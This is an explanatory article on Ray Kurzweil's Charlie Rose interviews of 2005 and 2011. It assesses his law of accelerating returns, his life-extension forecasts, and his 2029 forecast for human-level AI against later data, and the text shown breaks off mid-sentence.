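# Ray Kurzweil on Charlie Rose: the PBS interviews of 2005 and 2011

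## The three interviews and the argument behind them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author, best known for his forecasts about artificial intelligence and human longevity. He expects both to lead to what he calls the Singularity, a transformation of human life around the middle of this century, when people merge with machine intelligence far greater than their own. He presented these ideas to a general audience in 2005 and again in 2011 on *Charlie Rose*, a television interview programme named after its host. The programme began in 1991 and aired on weeknights on more than 200 stations of PBS, the American public broadcaster.

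Kurzweil came to the subject as an engineer. Richard Foster, introducing him at the talk the Council on Foreign Relations published as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), credited him with the first machine to read print aloud to blind people and the first large-vocabulary speech recogniser on the market. Kurzweil received the National Medal of Technology from President Clinton in 1999.

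The online archive of *Charlie Rose* has six entries for Kurzweil but only three interviews, because each interview appears both as a separate segment and in its full episode. Two books and a documentary film about him prompted the interviews.

| Air date | Full episode | Occasion | Archive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2005 | Edward Wong; Ray Kurzweil; Stem Cells | *Fantastic Voyage*, a book on health and long life written with the physician Terry Grossman | The science behind his ideas on radical life extension |
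| 1 November 2005 | Avian Flu; Ray Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* | Predicting trends, and the new book |
| 18 March 2011 | Crisis in Libya; "Transcendent Man" | *Transcendent Man*, with its director, Barry Ptolemy | The "singularity" and the future unification of technology and biology |

Fight Aging!'s *Ray Kurzweil Interviewed by Charlie Rose (Video)* (2005), a post from that August on a blog about longevity research, independently confirms the first interview. It linked to a video and urged readers to get it while it was still available. No full transcript of any of the three broadcasts appears to be public, so the best guide to what Kurzweil argued is what he wrote and said elsewhere in the same years. He probably made much the same case to Rose, but the archive's one-line descriptions are too short to confirm this.

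Sources give two dates for the 2011 interview. Smallbone (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil in the News*, written for a speakers' agency, told readers to watch on 3 March, the day after the film's release on iTunes. The archive gives 18 March and does not explain the difference. The later date fits the rest of the episode, which dealt with the United Nations' action on Libya, as the Security Council had authorised a no-fly zone on 17 March. *Charlie Rose talks to Ray Kurzweil* (Rose, 2011), published in BusinessWeek, is also dated 3 March, but it is a separate printed interview and not a transcript of the programme.

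The archive has no interview for two of Kurzweil's best-known books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *How to Create a Mind* (2012), and no other trace of a *Charlie Rose* appearance in either year has turned up. The archive may be incomplete, so this does not prove that he didn't appear.

Anyone who remembers seeing Kurzweil on public television in those years may still be right. David Gergen interviewed him on the PBS *NewsHour* on 13 September 1999 about his prediction that computers would match the brain's memory and speed by around 2020; KurzweilAI's *Jim Lehrer News Hour* (2001) gives the date. A week before the broadcast, Max More (1999), in *Fwd*, passed on a company notice that gave the topic as *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. For the later book, KET's *Ray Kurzweil and Jim Fleming* (2012) is a conversation of nearly an hour, dated 16 December 2012, from the Kentucky public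 broadcaster's series *Great Conversations*.

Interviews on the same books also aired on television channels unconnected with PBS. In *Ray Kurzweil on The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (2017) recommended one that a Manhattan cable-access channel had aired on 1 February 1999. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* describes another, on C-SPAN2 in December 2012.

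### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all his forecasts, whether about medicine, machine intelligence or solar power, on one argument. It began with a practical problem. An invention takes years to finish, and by then the components and the market have changed. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) writes that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, even when the laboratory can make them work. So he started to chart how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, to design for the parts that would exist when he was done.

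Kurzweil drew from those charts what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. His example at the Council on Foreign Relations was the computer. Engineers designed the first computers with pen and paper and wired them with screwdrivers. By 2005 a designer could produce a new one in weeks, because software worked out twelve layers of intermediate design. Growing spending adds to this feedback, because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. Spending on information technology had grown by 18 percent a year for fifty years, after inflation, even though each dollar bought more every year.

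Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gives a small mathematical model of this. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, dW/dt = bV. Together, these give dW/dt = abW. W therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which means that it grows exponentially, and so does V.

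The conclusion depends on the assumption that knowledge keeps yielding the same returns. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so that it takes twice the computing power just to keep knowledge growing at its old pace, growth becomes linear even though the feedback remains. The algebra doesn't rule this out, so the case for the law has to come from the historical data.

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per thousand constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001. He attributes this "double" exponential growth to increased spending, which speeds up the feedback loop.

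Kurzweil's yearly doubling is faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and he counts both gains. Twice as many transistors running at twice the speed is a fourfold improvement in two years, or a doubling every year. If the speed gain stops, the same calculation gives a doubling every two years.

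Kurzweil does not claim to foresee particular products. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he could not say whether Google's share price would be higher in three years, but could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010. He compared this to a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole follows precise laws.

### What doubling does to a forecast

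A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. If d = 1, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years and 1,048,576-fold in twenty. Kurzweil gave Rose these figures in round numbers in the magazine interview: a thousand times more powerful in ten years and a million times in twenty.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time d. If d is two years, ten years bring only five doublings, or 32-fold growth, and a thousandfold gain takes twenty years. Over twenty years, the totals for a one-year and a two-year doubling time differ by a factor of about a thousand.

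Kurzweil was not always consistent about the rate. In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said information technology was doubling every year, then promised a billionfold gain in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years multiplies the starting value by about 34 million. A billionfold gain takes about thirty doublings, or one every ten months. The shrinking doubling time could explain the difference, but then the forecast depends on both the growth and its acceleration continuing.

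Kurzweil thinks people get such forecasts wrong because they extend the recent past in a straight line. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and says it appeals to people because a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he illustrates the mistake with a parable about a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner watches for months, sees them cover less than 1 percent of the water, and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later (a factor of 128), they have covered the lake and killed the fish.

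Kurzweil's real-world example is the Human Genome Project. Critics in 1989 concluded from how little DNA laboratories could read in a year that the job would take centuries. By his account, the project was only 2 percent finished after ten years, but the amount of genetic data was doubling every year, and going from 2 percent to 100 percent takes fewer than six doublings.

Progress in sequencing and computing can be measured, but Kurzweil also applies the law to the overall rate of progress, which is much vaguer and which he says doubles every decade. When a Nobel laureate on a panel put self-replicating nanotechnology a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was about right at the current rate of progress, but that acceleration would cut it to 25. A rate that doubles every ten years needs about thirty years to deliver a century's worth of progress, so his answer again assumes that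 the doubling speeds up. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for overall progress, so another of his figures, "twenty thousand years of progress" in one century, cannot be tested the way a forecast of the price of a calculation can.

### The objection that growth levels off

Exponential growth in the physical world usually stops. Rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food, so their numbers would follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Kurzweil raises this example himself and accepts that every particular technology follows such a curve. He argues that when one method reaches its limit, the pressure to find another produces a replacement, so growth continues across the whole series of technologies.

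Kurzweil's evidence comes from computing, where he counts five successive methods, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors then replaced tubes, and the price trend continued. In 2001 he expected shrinking transistors to reach their own limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth paradigm. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but he places it well beyond this century.

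Four successful handovers are a respectable record, but a short one to base a law on. Other technologies have levelled off with no successor in sight. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and Concorde retired without a faster replacement. These cases contradict Kurzweil's essay, which extends the law to "all of technology". They don't contradict the narrower claim about information technologies, but Kurzweil would still have to explain why computing will always find its next method when aviation did not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, grants that Kurzweil knows every exponential is an S-curve in disguise. Aaronson shares much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook, but not his technological optimism.

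The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whom a journal had asked to review Kurzweil's book in 2005, challenged the chain itself. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. New paradigms would then delay the levelling-off but not prevent it.

Modis also tried to estimate how much growth was left. An S-curve and the matching exponential are hard to tell apart early on, and the gap between them reaches 15 percent only when the growing quantity is at about 13 percent of its ceiling. Kurzweil believed that technology was just reaching the "knee" of the curve, where growth becomes conspicuous. In the cases Modis examined, including American oil production and world population, the knee came at 7 to 13 percent of the final level. From there a quantity can grow at most about fourteenfold. For Moore's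 law, he estimated that less than an eightfold gain remained, and he drew its curve flattening out by the late 2020s.

Price data since then have matched neither man's forecast. The research group Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 of 2016, after inflation. That gain alone is well above the fourteenfold ceiling, although Modis's figure for Moore's law concerned transistors per chip, a different measure. Across AI chips generally, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. The growth is still exponential, as Kurzweil said it would be, but the doubling time is about 1.7 years, and the curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines would have brought it below eleven months by 2026. At 49 percent a year, performance per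 dollar grows about 54-fold in a decade, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubled every year.

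## August 2005: the forecast of radical life extension

Kurzweil's first interview with Rose was about medicine. In the episode of 3 August 2005, it came between Edward Wong's report on the violence in Baghdad and a segment in which the MIT biologist Rudolf Jaenisch discussed a bill to increase federal funding for stem-cell research. According to the Charlie Rose archive, President Bush had promised to veto the bill.

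One viewer who commented on Fight Aging! that week was surprised that the conversation had left out the Singularity and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and guessed that the producers found those ideas too shocking. The same viewer thought Kurzweil had stayed rational on a subject that could easily have made him look like a crackpot. Another wrote that Kurzweil was "off his loaf". A third, an admirer, saw no evidence at all for his more specific predictions, such as robots in the bloodstream. *Fantastic Voyage* and other interviews of the time are the sources for Kurzweil's argument.

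### The three bridges

Kurzweil had personal reasons for this interest. His father died of heart disease at 58, and he developed type 2 diabetes at 35. He told Brown (2006), in *Reprogramming your Biochemistry for Immortality*, that the conventional treatment made the diabetes worse, so he approached his health as an engineering problem.

In *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, Kurzweil and his co-author, Terry Grossman, accept that the medicine of the time could not stop ageing, but argue that it could keep their readers alive until better medicine arrived. Their plan has three stages, which they call bridges.

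Bridge One meant applying existing knowledge about diet, exercise, testing and supplements much more aggressively than most doctors advised. Kurzweil took 250 supplements a day and checked fifty or sixty blood values every few months. Once a week he had a drip of phosphatidylcholine, a component of cell membranes that he said declines with age. As evidence that the programme worked, he cited tests of "biological age" based on measures such as memory and reaction time. His result was 38 when he was 40, and 40 when he was 57.

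Kurzweil granted that people could dispute such tests. Even if the tests are sound, they cover one man with no comparison group, and they can't show which of the 250 supplements did anything. He and Grossman also had a commercial interest, since they sold about twenty supplement products of their own. He has since taken fewer pills, about 150 a day in 2012 and a reported 80 in 2024.

Bridge Two was biotechnology. In an interview with Hamilton (2005), in *Chasing Immortality*, Kurzweil expected it to mature in ten to fifteen years, so between 2015 and 2020, and to bring "to a large extent, mastery over our biology". He had several methods in mind:

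- **Switching genes off.** In RNA interference, short pieces of RNA block the messenger molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Kurzweil's favourite example was a gene that tells fat cells to hold on to calories. Mice without its effect ate ravenously, stayed slim and lived about 20 percent longer.
- **Replacing cells.** Doctors would turn a patient's skin cells into heart cells, discard any with DNA errors and inject the rest. Kurzweil thought that a year of repeated treatment could renew 99 percent of the heart.
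- **Blocking enzymes.** He pointed to torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that blocks an enzyme that lowers HDL, the "good" cholesterol. Pfizer was spending a billion dollars on the final trials.

RNA interference did lead to medicines, and American regulators approved the first one in 2018. Torcetrapib raised HDL as intended, but Pfizer abandoned it in December 2006 because more patients died on the drug than in the comparison group. Kurzweil had told Hamilton that he wouldn't rely on any single development, so this failure does not refute him, but it does show that a drug can act precisely on its target and still harm the patient.

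Bridge Three was nanotechnology, which Kurzweil expected between 2025 and 2030. Its main product would be nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell that would travel through the body, destroying pathogens, repairing DNA and clearing arteries. Some would improve on healthy organs. He said people could sprint for fifteen minutes without taking a breath if robotic cells replaced a tenth of their red blood cells.

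He often supported this with an experiment that had cured type 1 diabetes in rats. Kurzweil's *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006) presents it as proof that programmable devices were already working in the bloodstream of animals. But the device he describes is a capsule with pores seven nanometres wide, which let insulin out and keep antibodies out. It has no computer or motor, so it is far simpler than a robot that finds and repairs damaged cells. Kurzweil now expects nanobots in the 2030s.

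Kurzweil did not think a longer life would be enough by itself. He told Hamilton that people are not psychologically equipped to live five hundred years and would sink into boredom and despair. Nanobots in the brain would therefore have to expand human intelligence as well.

### Biology as an information technology

These dates depend on the claim that biology has become an information technology, which would make it subject to the law of accelerating returns. Drug developers used to try thousands of substances until one happened to work. Now, Kurzweil argued, they could read the genetic instructions behind a disease and design a drug to change them, so medicine would improve as fast as computing.

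His figures for reading DNA support him. He told Hamilton that sequencing one base pair, a single "letter" of the code, cost twelve dollars in 1990 and less than a tenth of a cent in 2005. The price therefore fell at least 12,000-fold in fifteen years, halving about every thirteen months on average. Laboratories had taken fifteen years to sequence HIV, but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus.

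Reading the code is only the first step. Researchers then have to work out what each part does, change it safely, and follow patients for years to see what happens. Kurzweil had price curves only for reading the code.

In the opening chapter of *Fantastic Voyage*, which AbeBooks reproduces, Kurzweil and his coauthor borrow an analogy from the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey: a house lasts as long as its owner keeps repairing it, and the same should be true of a body. They add that people understand houses completely but do not yet understand bodies. Kurzweil expected the reverse-engineering of biology to close that gap within about twenty years.

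Hamilton raised the view of Leonard Hayflick, an authority on ageing, that everything decays, living or not. Kurzweil agreed that complex systems decay if nobody intervenes, but replied that a person is a pattern, like the shape of water flowing around a rock, and that the pattern can persist while the material changes. This is a fair answer to the claim that repair is impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect the repairs by 2030.

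### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than one year to people's remaining life expectancy each calendar year. In 2024 Kurzweil told TIME that research was giving back about four months for each year that passed. At that rate, someone who can expect 20 more years would have 19 years and 4 months left after one year, and 13 years and 4 months after ten.

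If medicine instead adds fourteen months to life expectancy each year, the person has 20 years and 2 months left after one year, and 21 years and 8 months after ten. The expected date of death moves back by more than a year each year. This still isn't immortality, because life expectancy is an average. As Kurzweil said in StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*, a ten-year-old with a life expectancy of many more decades could die the next day.

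*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) lists official American life expectancy at birth as 77.6 years in 2005, 78.7 in 2011 and 79.0 in 2024, the latest year available.

| Period | Life expectancy at birth | Average gain per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2011 | 77.6 to 78.7 | 67 days |
| 2011 to 2024 | 78.7 to 79.0 | 8 days |
| 2005 to 2024 | 77.6 to 79.0 | 27 days |
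| Needed for escape velocity | | More than 365 days |

The average yearly gain since 2005 would have to become nearly fourteen times as large. Kurzweil could reply that exponential growth needs fewer than four doublings to do this, but the yearly gain was much smaller after 2011 than before.

Life expectancy rose from 76.4 years in 2021 to 79.0 in 2024, mostly because of recovery from the pandemic. The rise averaged about 316 days a year, which is close to the threshold, but the 2024 figure is only a tenth of a year above that of 2014. Fewer deaths from unintentional injuries, a category that includes drug overdoses, made up 45 percent of the positive contribution to the 2024 gain. Fewer deaths from heart disease and cancer together made up less than 16 percent.

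The next life expectancy figure will probably be a record too. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the death rate fell by 4.6 percent in 2025 to its lowest level ever, with declines in every age group. The report does not give a life expectancy figure.

Life expectancy at birth is only a rough proxy for what Kurzweil has in mind. Statisticians calculate it by applying one year's death rates to an imaginary group from birth to death, so it leaves out the future medical progress he is forecasting. It also counts deaths among the young, so a fall in overdoses can raise it without any change in ageing. A treatment that only a few old people receive would hardly change it.

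In MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil limits his forecast by saying that the gains will start with the people who are most diligent about their health. A national average cannot rule out that a small group is doing far better. But the limit also makes the forecast harder to test, since nobody publishes a life table for that group.

### A moving date

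*Fantastic Voyage* reported that many experts expected to pass the threshold within a decade, by about 2015, but that did not happen. In *Life Extension*, a Coast to Coast AM radio interview from January 2005, Kurzweil expected people to be able to arrest ageing within twenty years. That forecast also failed, as no approved treatment arrests ageing.

His statement to Rose in 2011 was looser. He looked forward to a tipping point "within a couple decades", when people's remaining life expectancy would start to grow rather than shrink as time passed. Read as two decades, that period ends in March 2031, more than four years from now. Life expectancy has risen by an average of eight days a year since the interview, which gives his forecast little support so far.

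Kurzweil has been more exact elsewhere. In 2012 he told Paul Solman of the PBS *NewsHour* that the point was fifteen years away, which means 2027. On StarTalk he named 2029, at least for people in touch with the technology. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his 2024 book puts it at 2030. In his MIT lecture in October 2025 he put it at "roughly 2032", and Ynet gave the same year in 2026. The forecast therefore slipped by about five years in the thirteen years from 2012 to 2025, so the date is getting closer, but the *Fantastic Voyage* forecast has slipped by about seventeen years in twenty.

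### AI and the pace of medicine

Kurzweil now relies mainly on AI to close the gap. By October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October.

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference abstract that counted 117 treatments developed with the help of AI, from 63 companies, that had entered trials in people. The furthest along is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified both the protein that the drug targets and the drug molecule itself. *AI Meets IPF* describes promising results from a phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. Insilico registered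 a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in July 2026.

The BBC described DSP-1181, an earlier drug candidate, as a world first for machine learning in medicine, but its development ended in 2022, IntuitionLabs (2026) notes.

These cases bear on an old objection to Kurzweil's timetable, that trials and human biology do not speed up as computers do. Putting a drug through every stage of trials takes about a decade and costs more than a billion dollars on average, and about 90 percent of candidates fail, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). Kurzweil expected Bridge Two in ten to fifteen years, so most of the drugs for it would have had to be in trials, or nearly so, when he spoke with Rose.

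Craig Venter, who helped to map the human genome, told Solman that he didn't think people would ever reach immortality, and that he knew "a little bit more about biological reality". Kurzweil answered that Venter was not appreciating exponential growth. But this assumes what is in dispute, since Venter knew as well as anyone how fast sequencing had improved and doubted that the rest of biology would advance the same way.

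Kurzweil's better reply is that simulation will replace much of the testing. At MIT he forecast that "digital trials" would replace human ones. His main evidence is AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Science Friday that scientists had worked out about 170,000 shapes by hand, and that the program then predicted 200 million. A computer can now quickly do what once took a laboratory months or years, and better knowledge of proteins could reduce the number of bad drug candidates that reach patients.

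However, a doctor cannot predict from a protein's shape what a drug will do to a whole person over ten years. Torcetrapib acted on the right enzyme, and its harm appeared only in a trial with thousands of people. To replace such a trial, a simulation would have to predict harms that nobody had thought to look for, and regulators would want to compare its predictions with results in real patients before they trusted it. That comparison might take weeks for a drug that treats an acute infection, but it could take decades for a treatment meant to add decades to life, unless researchers find an early measure of ageing that reliably predicts how long people live.

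## November 2005: The Singularity Is Near and its forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil returned three months later to discuss *The Singularity Is Near*, whose subject the August interview had apparently left out. According to the Charlie Rose archive, he appeared in the episode of 1 November 2005, after Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading expert on infectious disease, and a panel on avian flu.

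*Transcendent Man* may include a few words of the interview. The film opens with an interviewer introducing Kurzweil and telling him that the book is "some of the most frightening and yet hopeful stuff I've ever read". The transcript on the film's website does not name the speaker, and no source confirms that it was Rose. The argument below comes from the book and Kurzweil's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations on 30 November, not from the broadcast.

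### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil forecast that a machine would match people across the full range of intellectual tasks by 2029. He had to show that computers would be powerful enough by then and that somebody would know how to program them.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from simulations of small parts of it. Locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations per second. The regions that do this hold roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A similar calculation for the cerebellum, which handles skilled movement, gave 10^15. He added a margin and settled on 10^16, or ten thousand trillion, calculations per second.

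At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil said that $1,000 would buy a computer capable of 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed much sooner. In his book he gave the date as 2013, and he told the audience that Japan had since announced two such machines for 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in November 2011, so his supercomputer forecast was close.

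Kurzweil admitted that most experts did not yet share his confidence about the software. His plan was to reverse-engineer the brain, working out how it computes so that machines could use the same methods. He said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of about fifteen auditory regions. He expected models of all of the brain's several hundred regions by the 2020s.

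Kurzweil responded to an objection he associated with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that a brain may be too complicated to understand itself. He replied that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes and compresses to between 30 and 100 million, which he said was less than Microsoft Word. The rest comes from learning. A child's cerebellum begins with largely random wiring and fills up with useful information as the child learns to walk and catch a ball.

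This is a good argument that the design is fairly short. But a short design can still take a very long time to find, and the length of the genome is weak evidence of how long the search will take.

### What $1,000 buys

The hardware forecast for 2020 is easy to check. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 1.05 × 10^14 calculations per second at standard (single) precision. By then, $1,000 in 2005 money had become about $1,630, or enough for 0.82 of a card:

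0.82 × 1.05 × 10^14 ≈ 8.6 × 10^13 calculations per second

That is less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, five years after the date he gave. AI programs can often use much less precise arithmetic, and Nvidia quotes 3.35 × 10^15 operations per second for the card's four-bit mode. At that precision, the same money buys about a quarter of his estimate. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips improve by 49 percent a year. At that rate, standard-precision computing would reach Kurzweil's estimate around 2037 and four-bit computing around 2028. Nobody knows which precision is the fairer comparison with a neuron.

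Kurzweil's own data also show slower progress than he forecast. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have given a 262,000-fold gain, so computing was about 23 times as expensive as it would have been at that rate. He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

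This shortfall matters less than it seems to for the 2029 forecast, because human-level AI doesn't have to wait until a brain's worth of hardware costs $1,000. An AI company can spend billions of dollars on computing and then share one trained system among millions of users. The price of hardware matters much more for the 2045 forecast.

### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's measure of success is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 but left open many details that heavily affect the results, including how long the conversation should last.

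Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36 percent when they did not. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. Models have also passed in fifteen-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

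Five minutes gives a judge little time to detect a machine that imitates a person well. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They concluded that it was premature to claim a machine had passed the test. However, they tested GPT-4, a model from 2023.

A newer model has since done much better in long conversations. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 and saw their answers side by side. The model had written its own instructions for the role, and the researchers had it match the length of the human answers. They expected it to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from. Of the judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the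 machine and 3 were undecided.

Colloquial Finnish fooled many of the judges, who took slang as a sign of a human author. In rounds where they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of AI, so expert judges might have identified the machine more often. The standard for a pass was also lenient, since as many as 23 of the 36 judges could have been right without the result differing significantly from chance.

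Kurzweil has a bet on a much stricter version. In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no machine would pass by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer has to do both of the following:

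- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people

A committee that includes Kapor or his representative picks the judges. No known report describes a session held under these rules. The Finnish experiment comes closest, but its judges were volunteers from a university database who were rewarded with a raffle for gift cards.

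Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, so a machine could not talk convincingly about human experience. Some evidence supports this. Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But in the fourteen rounds of the Finnish games where judges relied on evidence of physical experience, they did no better than chance.

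Kurzweil has not claimed an early win in the bet. In 2014 he rejected reports that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test, and he expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. Barnett (2020) posted the bet as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. As of October 2025, forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

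### Other evidence on 2029

Passing for human in conversation is still a narrower achievement than matching people at every intellectual task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) tests a different skill with interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. At its release, people could solve every puzzle, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

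Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, as Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that part of the ability still depends on the software around the model.

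Leaders in the field now give dates close to Kurzweil's. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding milestone, before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Both men work for a company that sells AI, but they also know what its unreleased systems can do.

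Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999, when few experts agreed. In his 2024 book, he notes that a 2018 survey of AI researchers still put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. He also writes that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought a machine able to describe the content of a picture was at least two decades away, and that Google showed one the next month.

### A different route

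Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain, and he still held that view in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). In the book, he described the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain responsible for language and abstract thought, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Some respond to the strokes of a letter, others to whole letters, and others to words. He proposed building a digital neocortex that works the same way.

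That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers trained it on more than a million labelled photographs and let it adjust its own connections, without working from a detailed model of the brain. Developers of today's language models use the same general approach on a far larger scale. They train a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then refine it by rewarding good answers.

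Brain research has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. In October 2024, scientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working model.

Kurzweil could answer that neural networks were inspired by the brain. He had learned about the two main approaches to AI from Marvin Minsky at MIT in the 1960s. Programmers write down an expert's rules in the symbolic approach, while a network learns from examples in the connectionist approach. Kurzweil's 2024 book explains that the symbolic approach ran into trouble because any combination of rules can produce an error, and n rules have 2^n − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten rules. He argues that deep learning, the modern form of connectionism, is now recreating the powers of the neocortex.

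This is true of the general idea. Researchers modeled artificial neurons on biological ones, and the layout of networks like AlexNet was partly inspired by studies of the visual cortex. But the 2005 forecast was much more specific. It depended on yearly improvements in brain scanning and on models of several hundred brain regions, neither of which AI developers needed.

Kurzweil's 2005 claim that a fairly simple design could become very complex by learning has held up better. It describes a language model well, because the program that defines the network is short and training fills in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

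His estimate of the brain's computing power also looks reasonable next to the scale of modern AI training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, a brain would do about 6 × 10^24 in its first twenty years, so training one of these models takes at most about sixteen times as much computation. The comparison is rough, since a model reads far more than any person and has no body to control.

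Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers got more out of each calculation, which helps to explain how AI could stay close to Kurzweil's timetable even though hardware prices fell more slowly than it required. They also need computing power to find and test better algorithms, so Kurzweil was right to treat hardware as essential.

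If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for seeing that more computing power would make it possible decades before most experts expected, but that won't mean he was right about brain scanning. This matters for his next forecast, because merging people with machines does require a detailed understanding of the brain.

### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil did not date the Singularity to the first human-level machine. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion times as much:

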